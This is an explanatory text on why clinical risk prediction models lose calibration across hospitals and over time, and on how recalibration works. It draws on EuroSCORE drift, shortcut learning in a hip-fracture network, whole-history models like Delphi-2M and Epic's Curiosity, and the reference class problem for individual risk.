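Better measurement can also make predicted risks less accurate. Suppose half the variation in the blood pressures used for development was noise from hurried single readings. A regression fitted to these readings gives blood pressure roughly half its real effect, which is the right weight for readings that are half noise. If a second hospital averages several careful readings per patient, that weight is too small. High risks come out too low and low risks too high, with a calibration slope of about 2 if blood pressure is the only predictor. The equation would still rank patients better than before, because the readings are more precise.

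The same record can imply different risks in different settings. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from a screening trial that asked every participant about family history of prostate cancer. A "yes" could refer to a harmless cancer in an elderly second-degree relative. In ordinary clinics, doctors tended to record family history only when it was striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age. A "yes" in a clinic record therefore implied a higher risk than a "yes" in the trial, which is one reason the model underestimated risk in clinical patients.

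### Shortcuts in the data

Hospital data also contain traces of how staff worked. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a neural network to detect hip fractures in X-rays. The full collection had 23,602 images from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. The network's c-statistic was 0.78. They then tested it on groups of patients in which those with and without fractures were alike in other respects:

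| Test images | c-statistic |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

When everything was matched, the network predicted fractures no better than chance. Networks trained on the same images could identify the scanner model perfectly (c-statistic 1.00) and could often detect whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent. These details help predict fractures because staff send patients with suspected fractures along particular routes. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures better than the image did (c-statistic 0.89 against 0.78).

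All the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the study did not measure the loss in performance at a new hospital. A network that relies on signs of one hospital's scanners and routines could lose most of its ability to rank patients at another hospital, where these differ. Its calibration slope would then fall towards 0, because differences between predictions would no longer correspond to differences in risk.

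Part of the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 reflects real risk factors, since a recent fall does make a fracture more likely. The drop still matters to a doctor who already knows about the fall, because she counts it twice when she adds the network's result to her own judgement. Another group's hip-fracture model did not show this flaw when Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on it. Its c-statistic stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

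Medical records without images have the same problem. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of laboratory tests associated with mortality. For 68% of the tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. The Epic Sepsis Model's use of antibiotic orders, described earlier, is similar.

### Time

A hospital's patients, care and records change over time, so a model can fail even in the hospital that supplied its data. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, using patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on data from each of the next nine years.

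The c-statistics stayed at about 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated risk. The rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the overestimates followed this fall closely. The overestimates grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found the same general pattern of steady ranking and worsening calibration in models of death within 30 days of admission.

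EuroSCORE, the model of death after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

Predicted risk rose because patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Mortality fell anyway, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, and the researchers suggested that these improvements may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so monitoring only how well the model ranked patients would not have revealed the problem.

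Its replacement, EuroSCORE II, was published in 2012. In a study of 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, found O:E ratios between 0.50 and 0.95 in successive three-month periods. The calibration slope was around 1 and the c-statistic between 0.82 and 0.89. The new model overestimated mortality in the Netherlands from the start of the study but did not get steadily worse. That pattern is typical of a difference in baseline risk.

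Use of a model can also change the outcomes it predicts, because doctors act on a high predicted risk.

### Overfitting

Overfitting is a fault in the model's development and would lower its performance even on new patients from the same population. It belongs with the other causes because testers often discover it only at external validation, where it is easy to mistake for distribution shift.

The slope falls because chance patterns add spread to the predictions without any matching spread in real risk. If each predicted log-odds is the real value plus independent noise, then approximately

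slope = variance of real values / (variance of real values + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.5. Small samples and large numbers of candidate predictors make the coefficients noisier. Developers can shrink the coefficients towards zero to compensate, but *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) points out that this may help little when the sample is very small.

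Internal validation can separate overfitting from shift. If bootstrapping gives a calibration slope of 0.7 on the development data, overfitting is enough to explain a slope of 0.7 at another hospital. If the internal slope is close to 1, something about the new setting is probably responsible for the lower slope there.

Results from many hospitals also help separate faults in a model from the effects of local conditions. The Wang model's predictions of COVID-19 deaths were too extreme almost everywhere, which suggests a fault in the model itself. But its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) varied so much between hospitals that local conditions must also have contributed to the errors.

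### Why calibration usually suffers more than ranking

The c-statistic stays the same when better care lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount, or when all the predictions are too extreme, because the ranking of patients by predicted risk doesn't change. But a correct probability also depends on factors the predictors leave out, such as the quality of treatment, the definition of the outcome and the hospital's reasons for admitting people. Moving the model to another hospital is likely to change at least one of these.

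Recent results fit this explanation. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a thyroid cancer model whose c-statistic was nearly 0.90 at an outside hospital, but whose O:E ratio was 0.61 and calibration slope only 0.30. *Validation is not enough*, a study of several clinical AI systems already in use, found that calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination. The decline was more closely associated with changes in the data supply, such as missing or delayed inputs, than with changes in the patients or in how often the outcome occurred. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, linked overestimates closely to a falling event rate. The findings may differ because systems that read live records depend on a working data feed, while Davis's kidney-injury models ran on historical data.

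Some changes, such as noisier measurement and broken shortcuts, harm the ranking directly. When only the case mix changes, van Amsterdam expects a prognostic model's ranking to change more than its calibration. EuroSCORE is a prognostic model, but its ranking held while its probabilities became inaccurate. On this theory, a change in case mix cannot explain most of its drift, and a tester should look for something that changed the risk of otherwise similar patients.

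Van Amsterdam also concludes that if both measures stay the same at a new hospital, its patients were most likely not meaningfully different. This result is therefore weaker evidence that the model is robust than a test in which only one measure changed.

### How recalibration works

If a model still ranks people well, its probabilities may need only a simple correction. Recalibration leaves the model's coefficients alone and adjusts its output, using the same a and b that measure calibration:

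corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The simplest version of recalibration adjusts only the intercept, a, which is estimated from local patients. This multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. In EuroSCORE's last period, the average predicted risk was 7.6% (odds of 0.082) and the observed risk was 2.8% (odds of 0.029). The ratio of these odds is about 0.35, so a is about −1.05. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0875 and the risk falls to about 8%. A proper fit would use each patient's own prediction instead of the averages and would give a factor slightly below 0.35.

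The fuller version estimates both a and b, which also corrects predictions that are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, the corrected odds are the square root of the predicted odds. The two corrections have very different effects on low risks:

| Predicted risk | Odds multiplied by 0.35 | Slope of 0.5, intercept of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 20% | 8% | 33% |
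| 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 90% | 76% | 75% |

A tester who saw only patients with predicted risks of 90% could not tell which error the model had. The tester would also need to see patients with predicted risks of 10%, where one model overestimates risk and the other underestimates it.

With an intercept of 0, a slope of 0.5 pulls every risk towards 50%, which is unrealistic for an uncommon condition. If the average risk is 5% and predictions of 5% are correct, the intercept is about −1.47. A prediction of 20% then corresponds to a real risk of about 10%, and a prediction of 1% to about 2%.

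Neither version changes how patients rank by predicted risk as long as b is above 0, so recalibration cannot improve a poor c-statistic. If predictor effects have changed, correcting the model requires re-estimating its coefficients.

*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, using a model that predicts weak heart function from electrocardiograms. In 4,092 patients at three outside sites, the model's average prediction was 28.4%, but only 8.7% had the condition. The calibration slope was 1.06 and the intercept −2.01. A correction estimated from a separate group of patients at the development sites lowered the average prediction at the outside sites to 8.6%, with a slope of 0.99 and an intercept of 0.02. The c-statistic stayed at 0.88.

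Every prediction was too high because the developers had deliberately shown the model extra examples of the condition during training, not because of a distribution shift. They knew the cause, and it was the same at every site, so a single correction worked everywhere.

Adjusting the baseline also worked for Luijken and colleagues when there was a real difference in event rates. Before any change in how people reported their weight, the diabetes model had an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.47 among 15,464 people at a Japanese hospital, where diabetes was much less common than in the development data. The adjustment brought the ratio to 1.02.

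### Whether to find the cause first

Recalibration can make a model look accurate without fixing the cause of its errors. In an example from Swaminathan and colleagues, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because pathologists there grade tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, the original model will predict better at most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to switch to Hospital A's grading method, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong at Hospital B too. A third hospital cannot tell which version to use unless it knows why the original was miscalibrated at Hospital B.

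The original data for the Framingham model of heart disease came mostly from white Americans of European descent. The model overestimated risk in Japanese American and Hispanic men and in Native American women, and underestimated it in Indigenous Australians. Swaminathan and colleagues found that researchers adjusted the model for these groups without discussing why it was wrong. Changing the intercept for one ethnic group has the same effect as adding race as a predictor, which most developers would avoid without a good causal reason.

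Others recommend recalibration as the normal response to miscalibration. Riley, Ensor and colleagues prefer to adjust a model for a particular setting rather than discard it, because its coefficients often remain useful. Simple corrections can work about as well as complicated ones. *Improved Prediction by Dynamic Modeling* (2016) tested six ways of updating EuroSCORE on Dutch patients, starting with a change to the intercept. Many of these methods produced similar improvements, according to *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*.

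Patients need usable risk estimates even when nobody knows why the old ones failed. A surgeon who waited for a full explanation of EuroSCORE's drift would have kept quoting a 20% risk to patients whose real risk was about 8%, and some of them might have refused an operation that would have helped.

Local recalibration also needs local data, which many hospitals lack. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 events. At a mortality of 2.8%, a hospital that performs 500 operations a year would need about 3,600 operations, or seven years, to record 100 deaths, and care would change in that time. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that the US has about 5,000 hospitals with intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds, so a separate study at each is impractical. Knowing a cause of the errors, such as the way clinics record family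 history, can help hospitals that have no data of their own.

The positions differ less than they seem to, because Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration after some investigation and think even a partial explanation is useful. The c-statistic and slope can help a hospital decide how urgent the investigation is. When the ranking has held, the slope is near 1 and local data are plentiful, as in the Dutch results for EuroSCORE II, the hospital can reasonably correct the intercept at once and look for the cause afterwards. If the ranking has collapsed, as it would for the hip-fracture network at a hospital where its shortcuts no longer worked, recalibration would give nearly every patient a risk close to the average, about 3% if fractures were as common as in the original data. The network would then pass a calibration test but be useless for finding fractures.

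## Models that predict from a whole medical history

Researchers chose all eight predictors in the heart-attack equation. Some newer models instead take a person's whole list of recorded diagnoses and estimate the risk of nearly every disease at once. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) described one such model, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010.

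### From a list of diagnoses to a rate for each disease

Delphi-2M is a modified version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A language model predicts the next word fragment in a sequence. In Delphi-2M the sequence is a person's diagnoses, each paired with the age at which it was first recorded, for example asthma at 31, high blood pressure at 52 and type 2 diabetes at 58. Sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking are also inputs. Many people go years without a new diagnosis, so the researchers scattered "no event" markers through each history, one every five years on average. The model makes a new prediction at each entry, so the markers let its estimates change as a person ages.

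For each of 1,256 diagnoses, and for death, the model outputs a rate λ, the number of events to expect per unit of time. Three results follow from the rates:

chance that disease j comes next = λⱼ / Σ λᵢ

expected time to the next event = 1 / Σ λᵢ

chance of disease j within time t = 1 − exp(−λⱼt)

Suppose a woman's event rates add up to 0.4 a year, including 0.02 for diabetes. Her next event is 2.5 years away on average and has a 5% chance of being diabetes. Her chance of a diabetes diagnosis within one year is about 2%. The formulas assume that her rates stay constant until the next entry, which is reasonable only over short periods.

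Earlier diagnoses can greatly change a person's predicted rate of disease. A series of digestive diseases in one participant's record raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold by age 68.

The model can also simulate a person's future. It draws a random waiting time for every possible event, based on the event's rate, and adds only the event that comes first to the history. It then calculates new rates and draws again. When the simulation is repeated many times, the share of runs that include a stroke is an estimate of the person's risk of stroke.

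### Tests in Britain and Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 participants up to the end of June 2020. They then tested it in three groups:

| Test group | People | Gap between the history and the period predicted | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank participants left out of training | 100,639 | None | 0.76 |
| UK Biobank participants in 2021–22 | 471,057 | One year | 0.69 |
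| Danes aged 50 to 80, in 2017 | 1.93 million | One year | 0.67 |

The first test was the easiest because a new diagnosis often follows within weeks of another from the same illness, and the model could use everything recorded up to that point. When it predicted ten years ahead, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Most people in the second test had also supplied training data, though from earlier years.

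Moving the model to Denmark therefore lowered its average from 0.69 to 0.67, a loss of about 11% of its advantage over chance, which matches the median loss for the cardiovascular models in the Tufts registry. That is a good result without retraining, especially because the Danish registers had no data on weight, smoking or alcohol. But the averages cover hundreds of diseases, with a standard deviation of 0.09 in both countries, so the model probably ranked people only slightly better than chance for many of them.

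In the first test, predicted rates closely matched observed rates within five-year age bands. For Denmark, the article discusses only how well the model ranked people and gives no calibration figures, although its methods section describes comparing predicted and observed rates by tenths of predicted risk. The missing figures matter because the Danish diagnoses came from a national register of hospital admissions, while UK Biobank also includes general-practice records and participants' own reports. A difference in how diagnoses are recorded could easily shift the predicted rates without much effect on the ranking.

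Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores that doctors already use, and it predicted death better than the established scores. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. This is unsurprising because doctors also use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, but it shows the limits of predicting from a list of diagnoses, since two people with identical lists can have very different blood sugar.

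### Swapping histories between people

A model could match disease rates in a population while making little use of anyone's personal history. To check for this, the researchers gave Delphi-2M the histories of about 63,600 people up to age 60, simulated one future for each and compared it with what happened. The simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. When the researchers shuffled the earlier histories between participants, the simulated futures matched the real ones less well, so a person's own history carries useful information.

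Using a whole medical history improves predictions modestly. In the first simulated year, 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. Twenty years later, less than 14% were correct.

Shuffling medical histories among the people in a group leaves the same set of histories, so the total number of predicted diagnoses should barely change. A tester who compared only the totals could miss that every person had someone else's record.

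### When the record itself becomes a predictor

UK Biobank assembled each participant's diagnoses from general-practice records, hospital admissions, cancer and death registries, and questionnaires. Diagnoses of severe illnesses such as heart attacks come mostly from the hospital data. But UK Biobank did not have every source for every person and period. When someone's hospital records were missing, any diagnoses recorded only in hospitals were missing too.

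Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases recorded only in hospital, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people whose history already included another hospital record. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, a dangerous bloodstream infection, and the model predicted a rate eight times higher in people with any other hospital data.

Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker on average. Shmatko and colleagues attribute some of it to incomplete data, but the tenfold figure doesn't separate the two causes. For a user, the difference matters most when the model is given a record with gaps.

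Suppose two 60-year-old men have both had pneumonia and gallbladder surgery, one in National Health Service hospitals and the other in a private clinic abroad. The first man's history contains two hospital diagnoses, while the second man's contains only "no event" markers for those years, as it would if he had been well. If the model puts the first man's risk of septicaemia at 4 in 1,000 a year, an eightfold difference would put the second man's at 0.5 in 1,000, although their health is the same. The second man's estimate is too low because his illnesses are missing from his history and because people without hospital records rarely acquired hospital diagnoses in the model's training data.

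Someone who avoids doctors has a different problem, because the outcome goes unrecorded as well. Suppose 10% of a group develop kidney disease over five years, but only half of those people are ever tested for it. A model that predicts 5% for this group has an O:E ratio of 1 against the records and 2 against the true number of cases. It correctly predicts how few people will be diagnosed, but a user could easily mistake a low chance of diagnosis for a low chance of disease. More data of the same kind would not expose the error.

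Gaps in a medical record also vary in meaning, so a missing test can be a sign of good health in one patient and of neglect in another. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, points out that clinicians may omit a laboratory test they judge unnecessary and may record a diagnosis only when billing requires it.

Developers have tried to remove such effects. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score that also uses UK Biobank, excluded 3,452 data entries. Most could have leaked information about the outcome, and 243 reflected the study's administration and timing. Deleting fields would not be enough for Delphi-2M, because it has no field that names the source of a diagnosis. The model infers the source from the set of diagnoses in a person's record.

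Another approach is to estimate separately how likely a disease is to be detected. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) does this for chronic kidney disease in UK Biobank. In its model, body mass index and smoking affect only the risk of disease, while age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and existing illnesses also affect the chance that doctors detect it. The study excluded participants without linked general-practice records, so it provides no evidence about people with the sparsest records.

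### What a cohort of volunteers leaves out

UK Biobank participants are on average richer, better educated and more often white British than the general population. Volunteers also tend to be healthier. A model trained on them is likely to underestimate the risk of someone who has the same recorded diagnoses but is less healthy in ways the record doesn't capture. This difference in baseline risk could affect most of the British public.

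Most participants joined between the ages of 40 and 70. Because they had to be alive to join, the data contain no deaths before recruitment and far fewer deaths than national statistics would predict. Cancers and other often fatal diseases are also too rare at younger ages, because the people who died of them could not volunteer. Such a model would probably underestimate these risks for a 45-year-old. The researchers also had little data on people over 80 and do not consider the model reliable for them.

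UK Biobank recorded weight, smoking and alcohol on the day people joined, which was also the first day on which a death could appear in the data. A model could therefore predict a higher risk of death just because someone's weight had been recorded. To prevent this, the researchers randomly moved the dates of these entries up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also made the model underestimate the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight.

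Delphi-2M predicted lower disease rates for white participants and higher rates for people in deprived areas, as in the UK Biobank data, although neither ethnicity nor deprivation was an input. It must have picked up these gaps from the diagnoses. Some of the gaps reflect real differences in health, and others may reflect who gets diagnosed.

### Moving record-trained models between institutions

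The original team ran the Danish test of Delphi-2M, and no outside group appears to have published a test of the model. The code is public, but UK Biobank's access rules restrict the trained model, according to The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records*. This restriction will probably slow outside testing, since researchers more often validate models they can run themselves.

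Tests of similar models at other institutions often don't measure calibration, or they change the model first. In *CEHR-XGPT*, Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the records of about 2.6 million patients from Columbia University's hospital system. They report that it works well on outside datasets after they add the new institution's codes to its vocabulary and train it further on the new data. This is a practical way to adapt a model, but the results don't show how well the original model would work at a new institution.

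Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, ran a good test of how a model handles a change in record systems. They trained their model on 815,092 patients of British general practices, then tested it on 53,599 patients from other practices that used different software. It predicted future codes better than rival models, as measured by top-5 accuracy, which is how often a code that later appeared was among the five the model ranked most likely. A code can be in the top five with a probability of 40% or 2%, so top-5 accuracy doesn't measure calibration.

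The most favourable calibration result comes from a narrow setting. Dippel, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, predicted death and readmission within a year for 42,820 Swedish heart-failure patients. They report robust calibration and stable performance across hospital sites. But the six sites were in one region and used the same national coding systems, and every patient entered the study at a first hospital diagnosis of heart failure. The patients and their records therefore varied far less than those of a national consumer product would.

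Two studies with simpler inputs applied models further from their original setting without adapting them. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) tested a model built on German-coded records in two outside datasets. The median AUC across complications was 0.740 in the original data. Discrimination was lower in the outside datasets, where the AUCs for kidney disease, one of the complications for which the model transferred best, were 0.694 and 0.668.

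*COMBIO* (2026) is one of the few papers to give calibration figures. Its formulas use only routine blood tests, and the researchers took them from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and applied them to eICU, which covers intensive-care patients at many US hospitals. The calibration slopes were 0.69 for death in hospital and 0.70 for sepsis, so the predictions were too extreme. A whole-history model uses much more of the record, so its predictions could suffer more when record-keeping changes, but it might also find more signals that hold everywhere. Few published figures help determine which effect is larger.

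### Models trained on pooled commercial records

Another way to deal with differences between hospitals is to train on data from as many of them as possible. Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, pools its customers' de-identified records in Cosmos, which covered more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems in August 2025. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, used records from 118 million of these patients to build the Comet models, which Epic later renamed Curiosity. The models use medications, laboratory results, procedures and visits as well as diagnoses. They simulate many possible futures for a patient and count how often each event occurs.

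Comet matched or beat models built for a single purpose on most of 78 tasks. The researchers checked calibration for the number of office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions over the next year, and found it was good. Visits are among the things record systems capture best, so this is an easier test than predicting disease. The researchers did not test calibration within subgroups. They used only patients with enough recorded care, so the results don't apply to people with sparse records. Cosmos also has no record of care that patients received outside the participating systems.

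Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, extended the approach to 191 million patients, including 49 million children. The new model can predict death, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 for deaths within 7 to 30 days of a hospital admission and 0.92 for deaths within a year of an outpatient visit. The researchers divided the data by patient, with 172 million for training and 19.1 million for testing. Most test patients had probably used hospitals that also supplied training patients, so this is an internal validation despite its size. Testing the model on a few dozen health systems kept out of training would have measured how well it transfers to a new one.

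Nagarathnam and colleagues also compared predicted mortality with recorded deaths. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own premises but can miss deaths at home. If 10% of a group die within a year and a fifth of those deaths are never recorded, a model that predicts 8% will look perfectly calibrated. This underrecording is likely to be worst for outpatients followed for a year. The researchers write that their results don't establish calibrated risks for individuals, and they call for validation and calibration in each local setting.

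Counting simulated futures also limits how finely a model can distinguish small risks. Waxler and colleagues simulated 60 futures per patient to predict first diagnoses of six diseases, so the smallest estimate above zero was 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease, so a patient at average risk could only get an estimate that was either zero or too high.

Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, worked out how severe this is for rarer outcomes. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a patient has ten times the average risk, 100 simulated futures will contain no case of it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The patient's estimate is then zero, the same as almost everyone else's. The researchers' remedy is to forbid the outcome in each simulated future and note, at every step t, the probability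 pₜ that it would have happened there:

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Averaging this over the simulated futures gives a precise estimate even when the disease almost never appears in them. In records from MIMIC-IV and the University of Chicago, this method and a related one preserved calibration and matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations with far less computation, especially for the rarest outcomes. Both methods estimate the model's own probability more accurately, but they cannot correct a probability that is wrong because the record is incomplete.

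Very full records can also cause problems. Each simulation has a maximum length, and Nagarathnam and colleagues discard any that still do not reach the end of the prediction period after several attempts. This happens more often for patients with many recorded events, so the simulations that remain for the sickest patients may not be representative.

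## Why a model can be right about a group and wrong about a person

Every predicted risk is the event rate of a group, and this basic limit would remain even with complete records from millions of patients. If the heart-attack equation gives a man a risk of 8.6%, everyone with the same inputs gets the same figure, but he also belongs to many other groups, each with its own event rate.

### One person, many groups

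Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 people, and 100 of them have the event. The model is perfectly calibrated. But a blood test that the model doesn't use would split the same people into two very different groups:

| Blood test | People | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Positive | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Once doctors know the test results, they can see that the 10% prediction is twice the risk of the 900 people who tested negative and less than a fifth of the risk of the 100 who tested positive. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 20% would treat none of the 1,000 based on the prediction, although 55 of the 100 who tested positive will have the event.

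If the developers add the test to the model, the predicted risk for a person with a positive result rises from 10% to 55%, although the person's health has not changed. Adding smoking as a predictor would change the figure again. If half of the 100 people with positive results smoke, and the event rate is 80% in smokers and 30% in the others, a smoker's predicted risk becomes 80%. The figures of 10%, 55% and 80% are all correct, each for a different group. Statisticians call the group used to calculate the risk the reference class, and the reference class problem is that no single choice of group is the right one. A user who connects another set of records to an AI assistant changes the reference class in the same way.

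Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces the puzzle to the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1866 that any individual thing belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes". The mathematician Richard von Mises later called it "total nonsense" to give one value as an individual's risk. Stern recommends speaking of the probability of a heart attack given certain risk factors, because "probability of a heart attack" alone leaves out the group.

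One answer is to use the narrowest group available. Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely but have fewer members, so their event rates are less certain, and a group that matched the patient in every respect would contain only the patient. Different sets of predictors can also produce overlapping groups, neither of which is narrower than the other.

Stern shows how methods that perform equally well on a group can disagree about its members. In a population of six patients, three will have the event. A method sorts the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this, all with identical calibration and discrimination. But each patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group in only six of the nine, and each of the others is in it in three.

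Real models differ in the same way. Lemeshow and colleagues, whose study Stern reviews, applied two models that predict death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But their predictions differed by more than 20 points for 19.8% of patients, and by 10 to 20 points for another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

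### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues defined four levels of calibration in a 2016 conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. A model that meets one level also meets the levels below it.

| Level | What it requires | How a tester checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | O:E ratio near 1 |
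| Weak | Predictions are also neither too extreme nor too close to the average | Intercept near 0 and slope near 1 |
| Moderate | Among people with a predicted risk of r, a share r have the event, for every r | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values | No practical check |

The model that predicts 10% for everyone meets the moderate level. Whether it meets the strong level depends on its inputs. If the model receives the blood test result but gives it no weight, it fails the strong level, because people who test positive have a predicted risk of 10% and an event rate of 55%. If it never receives the result, it can meet the strong level and still be far off for everyone who takes the test. Even strong calibration therefore depends on which predictors the developers chose.

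The abstract's title describes strong calibration as something that "occurs only in utopia", and a rough calculation shows why. Measuring a 10% risk to within two percentage points takes about 860 people. A model with eight yes-or-no predictors has 256 possible combinations, so checking them all would take about 220,000 people, even if every combination were equally common. With 20 such predictors, there are more than a million combinations, and checking them would take about 900 million people. A model that reads a whole medical history has far more possible inputs than that.

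*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) therefore treats moderate calibration as the practical target. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains that if doctors use a moderately calibrated model to decide whom to treat, the expected result is at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. But this applies only to the population as a whole. In the blood-test example with a 20% threshold, the model advises treating no one, although treating all 100 people with a positive test would be better for that group.

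Moderate calibration is also hard to confirm. A model with numerical predictors may give almost every patient a different probability, so the tester has to smooth across neighbouring predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) suggests also drawing separate calibration curves for chosen subgroups, such as women before and after menopause.

Models often miss the lower levels of calibration too. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks, unlike those of real patients, were known. A model passed as weakly calibrated if its average prediction was within one percentage point of the truth and its calibration intercept and slope were each within 0.1 of ideal. With 3,000 training patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, a penalised logistic regression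 and two of three pretrained neural networks passed in 63–83% of samples. At an event rate of 3%, with a tighter limit on the error in the average prediction, they passed in only 35–50%.

### 59,400 models for the same 100 patients

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much one patient's risk estimate depends on decisions the patient never sees. They used data on women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium. They set 100 of these patients aside and trained many models to estimate the chance that each of the 100 had a malignant tumour.

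Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the tumour's largest diameter, the proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small projections with blood flow. They then varied this recipe to represent three kinds of uncertainty:

- Estimation uncertainty arises because developers have a limited sample. Another sample of the same size from the same population would give different coefficients.
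- Model uncertainty arises because nobody knows the best way to build the model. Developers choose the type of model, the predictors and the settings.
- Applicability uncertainty arises from the differences in measurement, record-keeping and populations that also cause distribution shift.

The researchers combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of measuring tumours and handling missing CA125 values, and training data from three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, which made 594 combinations. For each combination, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples, giving 59,400 models and as many estimates for each patient. They did this separately with 400, 2,000 and 10,000 training patients, drawn from synthetic data that imitated the real records.

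They summarised the spread of each patient's estimates by the 95% range, the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If those percentiles were 10% and 49%, the range would be 0.39. They also counted how many models gave an estimate on the opposite side of a 10% threshold from the majority, because doctors commonly use 10% to decide on treatment.

| Training patients | Average 95% range, only the sample varies | Average 95% range, everything varies | Models that disagree with the majority, only the sample varies | Models that disagree with the majority, everything varies |
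|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

AUC, the usual test of ranking, averaged 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so it did not reveal these differences. Larger samples nearly eliminated estimation uncertainty but barely reduced total uncertainty. With 10,000 training patients, varying only the modelling choices gave an average range of 0.18. For logistic regression, varying only the hospital gave 0.11, and varying only measurement and missing data gave 0.09. For one patient, the estimates from all the models covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1.

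The figure of 0.39 includes some models that a careful developer would reject. Some recipes split continuous predictors at the median, and another filled in missing CA125 values using the patient's outcome, which a doctor would not yet know. Individual AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Varying only the regression recipes gave an average range of 0.11. The share of malignant tumours also differed between the hospitals, from 23% in Malmö to about 50% in Rome, so recalibration would probably remove part of the hospital effect. Malignancy was also common, and ranges tend to be narrower for rare events.

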